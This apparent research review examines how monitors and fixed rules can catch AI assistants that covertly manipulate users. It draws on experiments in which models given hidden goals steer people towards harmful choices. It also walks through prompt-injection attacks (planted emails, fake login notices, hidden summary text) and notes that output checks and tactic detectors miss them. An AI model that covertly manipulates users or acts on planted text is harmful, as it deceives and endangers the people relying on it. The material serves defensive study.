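A monitor could look for that imbalance. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, or 29 words longer when the assistant had to conceal its aim. But an honest bookseller also writes more about the book they recommend and mentions the drawbacks of the others. The experiment had no assistant that sincerely preferred a book, so it can't show whether a monitor could distinguish a sincere recommendation from a sponsored one.

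True statements support some conclusions better than others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) had language models discuss conspiracy theories with almost 4,000 Americans. Models free to lie could substantially raise people's belief in a theory, but models told to give only accurate information were far less effective. A monitor that checked facts might therefore stop much of this kind of persuasion. It would help less if an assistant were steering its user towards one of two decent suitcases, because true statements can favour either.

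### The PUPPET study

The suitcase example shows that a monitor can fail in principle. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues tested existing detectors against changes in real people's beliefs. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain and called the resulting dataset PUPPET.

Each participant picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and answered a questionnaire about their background, personality and values. They then rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. After five to ten exchanges with an assistant running on GPT-4o, they rated the statement again.

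The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. The assistant had a harmful hidden goal, a beneficial hidden goal or no hidden goal, and in each case it either used the participant's questionnaire answers or did not. Harmful goals included encouraging unnecessary spending and making the user emotionally reliant on the assistant. Assistants with beneficial goals did the reverse, for example by pointing out cheaper options.

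Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. They compared the nine scores with how far each participant's rating had moved in either direction. Eight of the nine correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The highest, 0.137, came from a general rating of how persuasive the assistant was, and it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how participants ranked by belief shift.

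Language models did better when asked to predict the change in belief directly. Four models read the conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the participant's personal details made little difference for three of the four. Shen and colleagues concluded that safety work should move from detecting tactics towards auditing effects on belief.

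These results don't show that manipulation is invisible in the text. A detector that classified 100 manipulative conversations and 100 honest ones without error would still have zero correlation with belief shift if people's beliefs moved by ten points in both groups. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may still be good at finding tactics, which is what they were for. Testing that would require comparing their flags with the assistant's hidden goals instead of with belief shifts.

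The outcome measure ignored direction, so a participant who moved 20 points away from the assistant's position out of irritation counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. The average change was 3.3 points and the median was near zero, though individual changes varied widely. Some of that variation may come from people using a slider inconsistently the second time, which no detector could predict.

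The detectors and the predictors also faced different tests. The predictors knew the first rating, which is informative by itself because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points but can fall a long way. Shen and colleagues also appear to have scored the predictions on signed changes, which distinguish rises from falls. The gap between 0.137 and 0.46 therefore doesn't measure how much better predicting effects works than detecting tactics.

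The predictions were not very accurate. GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. GPT-4o also produced all the detector scores, using general prompts. These scores may not represent the best available detectors, since the fine-tuned detectors that Jiang and colleagues built did much better than LLM judges at finding exploitation.

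The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a high score for manipulative tactics is a poor sign that a user is changing their mind. In one result that favours detection, GPT-4o predicted belief shifts best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the assistant had a harmful goal and personal details to use. Shen and colleagues suggest that the persuasion in those conversations was easier to recognise.

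### Hidden goals with and without listed tactics

If manipulation depended on recognisable tactics, an assistant with a list of them should do more harm than one without. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, using 233 people and three versions of GPT-4o. Participants considered invented financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant.

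One assistant was neutral and tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering the participant towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same kind of goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychological research.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option (financial) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (financial) |
|---|---|---|---|
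| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden goal and listed tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the neutral assistant, but shows the same pattern. The list of tactics did not increase harmful decisions, but in the financial scenarios it roughly doubled the share of participants who noticed something. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation more noticeable without making it more effective.

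Even the assistant with the list rarely used tactics people associate with scams. It used urgency in 3% of its financial replies and 0.3% of its emotional ones, and guilt trips were also uncommon. It more often used charm and appeals to pleasant feelings, which are harder to tell from ordinary friendliness.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm, but they also gave their simpler assistant the participant's personality traits, promised it points for success, and told it to consider the person's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy. GPT-4o could presumably use many manipulation tactics without being given a list. The experiment shows that an operator needs no expertise in psychology to cause harm, but a detector might still have found tactics in the replies.

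Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted the tactics Gemini 3 Pro used in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a covert goal in two conditions, telling it to use manipulative cues in one and not to deceive anyone in the other. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

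In the policy conversations, an LLM judge looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or got them to sign a petition or donate. The version with instructions to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing preferences in the investment task and reverse more people's preferences in the health task.

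*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, uses "propensity" for how often a model uses manipulative tactics and "efficacy" for how successfully it changes minds. A monitor that counts cues measures propensity, which did not reliably predict efficacy in this research.

Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. A monitor that only added up the cues would miss this difference. However, Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make those cues look less effective than they are.

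### How much covert persuasion achieves

Failing to detect covert influence may matter little if that influence is weak. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence that it is weak. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

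Those eight weeks moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change too small to distinguish from zero, but a more sensitive three-question scale showed a statistically significant shift of 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against participants' view moved support by 21 points.

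The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money, and they later added economic news and suggested topics to create more. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. Among those who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation, so lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. A typical covert conversation devoted only 54 words to basic income, about a quarter of the amount in the open one.

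Participants with the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. This happened even though the researchers had used another model to remove some closing paragraphs where the mention of basic income seemed forced, in effect using an output filter to make the persuasion subtler.

The results are reassuring about politics, which people seldom discuss with chatbots, but less so about shopping. Someone who asks an assistant to recommend a book has already raised the subject, and every reply is a chance to steer them. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues also suggests that an assistant has more influence when the conversation is about the subject itself. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable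 version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and some of the shift remained three weeks later.

Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders can detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Their own chatbot had to mention basic income to argue about it. If a chatbot instead steers users by leaving things out, an auditor may be able to see this only by comparing many replies. The method they propose allows for that comparison, since it checks whether a chatbot starts answering the same prompts differently.

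### Tactics, intent or effects

Tactics are the easiest target for a monitor that reads replies, and they give the user something to check. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) highlights the phrase that contains a tactic and names a hidden incentive it may serve. Tactics can also matter when they fail, since trying to frighten someone into a decision is wrong even if they ignore it. But as Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and counting cues in the wording gives only weak evidence of such harm.

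A monitor that targeted persuasive effects would flag good advice as well as manipulation, because both change minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at persuasion, largely by supplying more information more quickly. A tactic detector would probably not flag a reply full of relevant facts, but an accurate effects monitor would, whether the assistant was selling a bad investment or persuading someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

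The two suitcase recommendations differ in intent, but Jiang and colleagues found that intent is hard to infer from the text when an assistant poses as a neutral adviser. It is easier to investigate outside the conversation, by reading the operator's instructions or by comparing the assistant's recommendations with those the same model makes without those instructions.

A live monitor should therefore look mainly for tactics, and check recommendations against a catalogue or other records where it can. Reviewers could use predicted effects to help decide which conversations to read first, especially when money or health is at stake. Audits are better suited to finding hidden goals. An auditor could ask both shopping assistants for a suitcase several hundred times, varying the budget, the trip and the products on sale, and check whether either kept recommending the Harrow when something else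 suited the customer better.

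## The view that systems should limit what a reply can do instead of judging its wording

An auditor can ask a shopping assistant several hundred questions, but a live monitor often has to judge a single reply. Security engineers at OpenAI and Microsoft assume that some manipulation will get past any detector, so they try to limit what it can achieve.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) bases the argument on attacks against ChatGPT. Early attacks planted text that simply gave the assistant orders, but the most effective ones now resemble the stories con artists tell people. OpenAI gives the example of an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. Among some ordinary chores, the email says that the reader's assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance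 system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails about a new employee.

A filter would need information about whether the company has such a system to recognise this email as an attack. OpenAI therefore compares the task to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context". It suggests treating the assistant like a customer-support worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds.

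OpenAI makes this argument about filters on what an assistant reads, and only part of it applies to monitors on what an assistant writes. A monitor that reads only the fake account notice in ChatGPhish has the same problem. It may have even less evidence than an input filter, because the planted email contains an order to send data somewhere, while the reply may contain only a polite sentence and a link. But an output monitor can ignore all the planted text that failed to influence the assistant. If it also reads the user's request, it can detect that someone who asked for a summary is getting a login page. Some manipulation is also recognisable without outside facts. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained could often identify replies that used a customer's money worries against them, without information about whether the offer was any good. The comparison with lie detection fits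 false notices and slanted recommendations better than it fits emotional pressure.

Even for input filters, OpenAI may be too pessimistic. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a dedicated injection detector flagged every reworded version of planted text telling an agent to leak a secret, and raised no false alarms. But those texts all contained an instruction. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), which covers assistants that search many sources and write a report, notes that planted text can also persuade without instructing, for example through true evidence or a page rewritten to be more convincing. A filter that looks for instructions will miss such text. The paper cites tests in which content safety classifiers and filters for odd-looking text detected none of this kind of manipulation.

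### Sources, sinks and the check between them

OpenAI's alternative uses source-sink analysis, a method from traditional software security. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the system, such as a web page the assistant reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An engineer lists the sources and sinks, traces how text from a source could reach a sink, and puts a check on each path.

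Suppose the link in the ChatGPhish notice leads to a login form. The source is the web page, because an outsider wrote part of it. The sink is the link, because the form behind it would send the user's password to the attacker. Before displaying the reply, a program can compare the reply's links with those in the page, the user's message and a list of OpenAI's account pages. It finds that the login link came from the page. It can then remove the link, show where it leads, or tell the user that the notice came from the page and not from OpenAI. The program doesn't have to decide whether the notice sounds urgent, so it would treat a calmer notice the same way.

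OpenAI's examples mostly concern actions the assistant takes itself. In this case the user takes the dangerous step, so the designer must also treat the user's screen as a sink. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that can do this. It tracks which sources influenced a piece of text, and returns an error instead of showing the text to the user if those sources are not trusted enough. Without exceptions, such a rule would stop an assistant from summarising most web pages.

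These designs need labels that record where each piece of information came from. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent that keeps such labels. It writes a complete plan before reading any outside text, and a separate program checks the plan before it runs. Each result has a label for how far the system trusts it, which stays attached when the agent stores the result for later. In their example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice, which contains an attacker's bank account number, and on Tuesday tells it to pay. The invoice can do harm without a hidden instruction because the agent would follow the user's plan with the wrong account number. SPA rejects plans that use untrusted data for an action that requires trusted data.

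On AgentDojo, a test of how agents cope with planted text, these checks reduced the attack's success rate to zero. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks involve acting on outside information. Girrens and Wang measured what the agent did, so their results don't show whether labels would stop a reply from misleading its reader.

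Labels also lose precision when a language model mixes its sources. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a system must currently assume that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote. A summary of ten pages would carry ten labels, and a user would not know which applied to a particular sentence. Links are easier to trace, because a program can search each source for the same address.

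A label that names only the website can also mislead. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that one screen mixes trusted and untrusted content, and proposes separating what the site's operator controls from what its users wrote. In ChatGPhish, a label naming the legitimate software site that held the planted text might have made the fake notice more believable.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft check

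OpenAI built its best-documented control, Safe Url, to stop private data from leaking through web addresses. If an attacker gets an assistant to load a URL that contains the user's email address, for instance, the site's owner can read the email address in the server's logs.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check. A crawler with no access to users' conversations collects addresses from the public web. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, Safe Url checks whether that exact address is in the collection. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so ChatGPT can load it. Otherwise, ChatGPT either tries a different site or shows a warning, titled "Check this link is safe", that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation. OpenAI decided not to rely on a list of trusted sites,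 partly because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. It also worried that a strict list would produce frequent warnings and teach people to click through them.

OpenAI's announcements give no figures for how many leaks Safe Url prevents. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the control a significant improvement but says that some leaks remain possible. Its author reported this type of leak to OpenAI in 2023. Safe Url also offers little protection against a fake login page, because the page's address will pass the check once the crawler has found it. OpenAI warns that a verified address does not make the page trustworthy.

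Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini checks where links lead, using Safe Browsing, the company's service for identifying dangerous sites. If a summary would include an unsafe link, Gemini replaces it with the words "suspicious link removed". Gemini also does not display images from outside addresses, since loading an image can leak data just as opening a link can, and it asks for confirmation before risky actions such as deleting calendar events. If it withholds an answer because a file contains suspicious content, it notifies the user with a yellow banner that links to an explanation. In other cases, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, it answers without using the suspicious part.

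Google reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure does not cover links in Gemini's replies. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google measures each defence's effect by running simulated attacks with and without it, but he gives no results for individual defences. He adds that engineers can change fixed rules through a configuration update, which is faster than retraining a model.

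Microsoft has similar controls in Copilot. Microsoft (2025) separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its deterministic defences block images and certain untrusted links that could carry data out. Users must also approve and send any email that Copilot drafts. *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps* (Gandhi, 2025) describes a further check on a link's reputation when the user clicks it. If the site looks questionable, the user sees a warning that encourages them to cancel, according to *Defender for Office 365 Protects M365 Copilot Chat* (Miller, 2025). Neither source gives a detection rate.

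Gandhi also announced that Copilot would stop removing links from a reply if they appeared in the material it had used to write the reply. Under a related rule, the web tool in Anthropic's Claude opens only addresses that the user typed or that its own search returned, although Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher had found a gap in this design. Such rules make sense against leaks, where the model has just assembled the dangerous address from private data. But in phishing, the attacker often writes the address in advance and the assistant copies it correctly, so a company that wants to stop both can't treat a link as safe just because it appeared in the source.

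ChatGPT's strictest setting is Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI extended to personal accounts in June 2026. It turns off live browsing, images from the web, agent mode and several other features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) also announced a warning label for features that carry extra risk, such as internet access for its coding assistant. The label doesn't show users where a particular sentence or link came from. It is also not clear that Lockdown Mode would have stopped Radware's fake checkout page, which ran in the victim's own browser, outside the network OpenAI controls.

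### Why a record can be more exact than a judgement of tone

A program can check whether a link appeared on an untrusted page by comparing addresses, and any other program comparing the same addresses will reach the same answer, but careful people may disagree about whether a sentence exploits someone's anxiety. An attacker can also make a notice sound calmer without changing where its link came from. Similarly, Willison (2026) praised Lockdown Mode because its limits do not depend on the judgement of an AI system, which a sufficiently devious attack could subvert.

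*Silent Egress* (2026) provides some experimental support. The researchers got an agent to leak data while it gave the user a normal-looking reply. Checks on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks. Monitoring network traffic revealed them, with no false alarms in the control runs. The comparison was bound to favour network monitoring, though, because the harm was itself network traffic. If the harm had been a false belief, the traffic might have looked normal.

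A program can also correctly identify where a link came from but misjudge whether it is dangerous. Most links on ordinary web pages are harmless, so a monitor that blocked all of them would have a very high false-positive rate. Google and Microsoft reduce this problem by checking reputation, but a new phishing page may not have a bad reputation yet.

Sometimes the record of origin is wrong. A company that plants a memory through a "Summarize with AI" button puts its request where the user's words normally go. SPA treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it would need a way to detect that the user had clicked a button instead of typing the prompt. Microsoft lets users view and delete what Copilot has stored, but they would have to suspect a planted memory before they looked for one.

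### Replies with nothing to block

All these controls need something to act on, such as a link, a file or data that the assistant sends. Suppose an assistant tells a user that their bank has noticed a suspicious payment, and gives them a phone number to call. The reply involves none of these, but the user may still call and read out their card number to a criminal.

Microsoft describes a finance analyst who clicks "Summarize this article" on a trusted news site, unaware that hidden text in the link tells the assistant to make the summary highly negative. The assistant doesn't run any code or send any data, but the analyst may base a decision on the slanted summary. One of Microsoft's remedies, stripping the hidden text before the assistant reads it, would work here but not if the article itself were slanted. Lockdown Mode has the same limit. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a malicious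 instruction in an uploaded file could still cause an incorrect answer.

Companies may also not regard such cases as security problems. In its 2025 account, Microsoft counts planted text as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an unintended action, and notes that influencing a model's output often has none. Android Authority reported on a demonstration in which invisible text led Gemini to recommend a malicious site for a discounted phone. Google reportedly did not consider this a security bug. A link check could at least have examined that site, but if a company's list of sinks includes only data transfers and actions, its engineers have no reason to protect the user's beliefs.

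Asking the user for confirmation doesn't help much here either. It works well when an attacker has fooled the assistant but not the user, who can see that something is wrong and refuse. If the assistant has convinced the user that a voucher is better than a refund, the user will confirm the choice. A spending limit would still cap the loss, as it does for the support worker who gives refunds.

### Combining the controls with a text monitor

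The controls work best against planted text, and only when it leads to a link, a file, a data transfer or an action. They do little about an operator's hidden goal. When a shop's assistant recommends the product with the highest commission, the link leads to the shop's checkout and comes from the source the user would expect. A platform that hosts the assistant could treat the operator's instructions as another source, but it would need access to them. Learned tendencies have no outside source to trace, and if a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief about a medicine, there may also be no link, file, data transfer or action to restrict.

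A text monitor could therefore take over where the controls run out. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| What the reply leads the user to do | What a fixed rule can check | What remains for a text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Open a link and log in | Where the link came from, and whether the site belongs to the company that runs the account | Whether the reply pressures the user to act |
| Open a file | Whether the file contains a form or code that sends data elsewhere | Whether the reply gives a false reason for opening it |
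| Call a phone number | Whether the number appears in the company's official listing | Whether the reply invents an emergency |
| Buy a product | The price, the seller and a spending limit | Whether the reply exploits the user's worries or describes the alternatives unfairly |
| Believe a claim | Which sources the assistant read | Almost everything |

The monitor would work better if it could see the records that the rules use, including which source a sentence came from. These records help most when the assistant has copied or closely paraphrased a sentence, and less when it has blended several sources.

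The monitor's score could also determine how strict the rules are. If a reply scores as mildly suspicious, the system could disable its links and leave the text readable. A false alarm would then inconvenience the user but not withhold the answer, so the developer could set a lower threshold than for blocking whole replies. However, the monitor should not be able to relax a rule. If a low score could re-enable a login link from an untrusted page, an attacker would only need to write a notice that scored low.

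## Whether urgency and authority separate manipulation from honest advice

Claims of authority and demands for a quick response are the obvious cues for a text monitor that checks replies for pressure. Most of the evidence on what pressure looks like in writing comes from phishing emails, which researchers have studied for far longer than assistants' replies.

Some phishing researchers measure whether a cue makes people comply, while others measure whether it is more common in phishing than in genuine mail. Only the second measurement can show whether a monitor could use the cue to detect manipulation. A claim of authority might double the number of people who click a link, but it would be useless as a warning sign if real banks and employers claimed authority just as often. Conversely, a misspelled company name might make most readers less likely to click and still be an excellent sign of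 fraud.

### Cialdini's principles and how researchers code them

Studies of phishing language often start from six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in 1984. For each principle, the table pairs a phishing example with an invented honest message that relies on it too. The phishing examples are adapted from *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* by van der Heijden and Allodi (2019).

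| Principle | Why people comply | Phishing example | Honest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | They feel they should return a favour | We work hard to protect the network, so help us by securing your account | We repaired your bike for free, so please consider leaving a review |
| Consistency | They want to act in line with what they have already said or done | You agreed to our terms, so click here to lift the suspension | You planned to save £100 a month, and this month's transfer is due |
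| Social proof | They follow what other people do | All customers must verify their accounts again | Most of your team has finished the fire-safety course |
| Authority | They obey people in charge, partly for fear of punishment | A demand signed by an executive vice president | The tax office requires a return by 31 January |
| Liking | They say yes to people they like or resemble | We care about you, so confirm your identity | It was good to see you on Monday. Could you read my draft? |
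| Scarcity | They value what is limited | Update your details within 48 hours or lose access | Registration closes on Friday |

Researchers often treat urgency as a form of scarcity, because a deadline limits the time available. Van der Heijden and Allodi doubt that persuasion principles such as scarcity can separate legitimate from illegitimate messages, since anyone trying to influence people will use some version of them, whether in an advertisement, an office policy or a scam.

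*Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) describes reading 200 phishing emails and marking each passage that used a principle of persuasion. Of these emails, 116 used authority and 68 used scarcity. The counts cover only phishing, so a monitor's developer would also need to know how many of 200 genuine emails used the same principles.

Coding by hand is slow, so larger studies automate it. Van der Heijden and Allodi labelled 99 emails and trained a program to find the words typical of each principle in a collection of more than 80,000 emails. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, instead listed words and phrases for each cue and counted how often they appeared. Their urgency list includes "act now" and "expires today".

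Researchers who use the same name for a cue may be measuring different things. The emails that van der Heijden and Allodi studied imitated a European bank, and their authority words mostly concerned laws and regulations. The authority list that Hamid and colleagues used includes "department", "team" and "support", which are common in all kinds of office email. In other experiments, an authority email is one that seems to come from a chief executive. These differences probably explain some of the disagreement between phishing studies.

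### Which cues make people comply

Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2015), in *Breaching the Human Firewall*, asked 121 university students whether it was safe to click the link in each of 12 emails. Four were genuine, four were ordinary phishing and four were spear phishing (phishing written for a particular person or group). Within each set, one email appealed to authority, one to scarcity, one to social proof and one to none of these.

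The students rated links as safest when the email appealed to authority, but the difference from emails with no appeal was not statistically significant. The study also used only one email for each combination, so an odd feature of a single email could have affected the result.

Earlier researchers had sent simulated phishing emails to people's own inboxes and reached opposite conclusions about how well appeals to authority work. Butavicius and colleagues cite a study by Wright and colleagues that found authority the least effective technique and one by Halevi and colleagues that found it the most effective. According to *Lumen* (2021), the study by Wright and colleagues had more than 2,000 participants, who responded most to emails that relied on liking.

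The findings on urgency conflict too. *Predicting susceptibility to social influence in phishing emails* (Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues, 2019), a role-playing study with 985 people, found that scarcity and social proof worked worst and that consistency and reciprocity worked best. Van der Heijden and Allodi measured visits to phishing sites and agreed only about consistency. In their data, scarcity went with more clicks, reciprocity with fewer, and authority had no clear effect. Each additional scarcity word went with about 2% more clicks, but that estimate rests on only 38 data points. They also could not see how many people had received each email, although they found no sign that this had distorted the results.

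Other work suggests that urgency makes phishing emails more effective. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) reports an average susceptibility of 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without, the largest difference for any email feature. *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* cites *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018), by Williams, Hinds and Joinson, as one of the studies suggesting that authority and urgency are among the more successful techniques. It also cites a later study by De Bona and Paci in which urgency worked better than authority.

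A cue can also make people more wary. In the ordinary phishing emails that Butavicius and colleagues used, participants judged links safest when the email made no persuasive appeal. The researchers suggest that pressure looks suspicious in an email that shows no knowledge of its recipient. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on who falls for phishing, describes an experiment by Lawson and colleagues in which authority and scarcity made people more likely to identify an email as phishing, while liking made them more likely to accept it.

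Research on AI-written phishing has not settled whether urgency separates manipulation from honest advice. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested personalised phishing emails written by language models and found that, of participants' positive or negative comments about urgency, 52.4% were positive and 47.6% were negative. One participant said that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another took any pressure as a warning and wondered why the matter had to be urgent.

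Differences between people may matter more than differences between cues. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between employees. Clicking, which also brought up a training page, itself raised the chance of clicking again by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This effect was stronger when the next email used similar cues, which suggests that some people are more susceptible to particular kinds of appeal.

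This research is useful once somebody knows that a message is fraudulent. Van der Heijden and Allodi designed their method to help a bank's response team decide which known phishing sites to shut down first. Someone reviewing an assistant's flagged replies could prioritize them the same way, but would first need a monitor that flagged the right ones.

### How often honest messages use the same cues

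The likelihood ratio of a cue measures how strongly it points to manipulation. It is the share of manipulative messages that contain the cue divided by the share of honest messages that contain it. If urgent wording appears in 60% of manipulative messages and 20% of honest ones, its likelihood ratio is 3, and a monitor that flagged every message with urgent wording would have a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%. A ratio of 1 means that the cue is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it points towards honesty.

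In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) created 146 emails for an invented company, 69 of them phishing and 77 legitimate. Many came in pairs about the same subject, such as a payroll change or a shared document.

| Cue | Phishing emails | Legitimate emails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent language | 62.3% | 10.4% | 6.0 |
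| Request for personal information | 31.9% | 6.5% | 4.9 |
| External sender | 73.9% | 18.2% | 4.1 |
| Generic greeting | 60.9% | 45.5% | 1.3 |
| Link | 66.7% | 51.9% | 1.3 |
| Attachment | 27.5% | 24.7% | 1.1 |

The ratio that makes urgency look like a good sign of phishing here partly reflects the researchers' choices. ChatGPT generated the emails from earlier examples, and the researchers revised its prompts and edited the results until the mixture of cues suited them. Some of the counts are also small. Only five legitimate emails asked for personal information, so one or two more would have considerably lowered the ratio for that cue.

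Winokur and colleagues then gave 30 people a short training course on phishing and asked them to classify the emails as phishing or legitimate. Each additional cue made a phishing email easier to recognise, but in a legitimate email it reduced the odds of a correct classification by about a third. People who look for these cues will therefore distrust honest messages that contain them.

Hamid and colleagues found a much weaker signal in 82,078 emails from six public collections, slightly more than half of them malicious. Urgency words made up 0.38% of the words in the average malicious email and 0.22% in the average legitimate one. These averages overstate how well urgency separates the two groups, because a few emails full of urgency words can raise an average while many others contain none. Their reported effect size for urgency converts to an AUROC of about 51%, barely better than guessing.

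Authority words were slightly less common in malicious emails (0.31% of words) than in legitimate ones (0.40%). Words on the fear list were about three times as common in legitimate mail, presumably because the list included ordinary office words such as "risk", "problem" and "error". Words meant to build trust or appeal to greed were better signs of fraud.

Even a model that combined 11 categories of wording raised many false alarms. It flagged 7,406 of 8,569 malicious test emails (86% recall) but also 3,628 of 7,847 legitimate ones (a 46% false-positive rate), so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only 1.9.

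A model that used all the words in the emails was right 98.5% of the time, so the text contained more information than the cues captured. Some of that information may have been about the emails' subject rather than their honesty. For example, technical discussion appeared almost entirely in the legitimate mail, which would help a model classify emails in these collections but not detect a fake email from the IT department.

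Hamid and colleagues warn that much of their malicious mail is old spam and fraud that promises rewards. Notices threatening to suspend an account are probably underrepresented, so authority and fear might be better signs of phishing in a modern inbox, or worse ones, because real companies send account notices too. The ratios can also change as attackers change their style. *PEEK* (2024) reports that some phishing emails developed with language models used less urgent wording than ordinary phishing and gave calmer, more detailed explanations.

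Butavicius and colleagues showed students spear-phishing emails that used the wording of genuine university emails and differed only in where the link led, so every cue in the visible text had a likelihood ratio of 1. The students judged the link safe in 77% of the genuine emails and 71% of the spear-phishing ones. If declining to call a link safe counts as a flag, the students' recall was 29%, their false-positive rate was 23% and the likelihood ratio was about 1.3.

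When these emails appealed to authority, the students could not tell fake ones from genuine ones at all. Yet the researchers had explained beforehand how to check a link by hovering over it, and the link's destination obviously had nothing to do with the email.

### A genuine and a fake bank alert

In an invented example, a bank sends a customer this message: "Northbank fraud team: we have stopped a payment of £640 to Alder Electronics. Tell us within two hours whether it was you. Use the Northbank app or call the number on your card."

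A criminal sends another customer a message with the same first two sentences but a different ending: "Reply with the six-digit code we have just sent you. Please do not call your branch, as this will delay the refund."

Both messages are written in the bank's name, set a deadline and demand a response. These features are justified in the genuine alert, because the bank needs to know whether to release the payment. A monitor that scored only urgency and authority would treat the two messages alike. The frequencies in the table are made up for illustration.

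| Feature | Fake alerts | Genuine alerts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks for the bank's fraud team | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Sets a deadline or demands an immediate response | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Tells the customer to do something | 100% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Asks for a password or one-time code | 60% | 1% | 60 |

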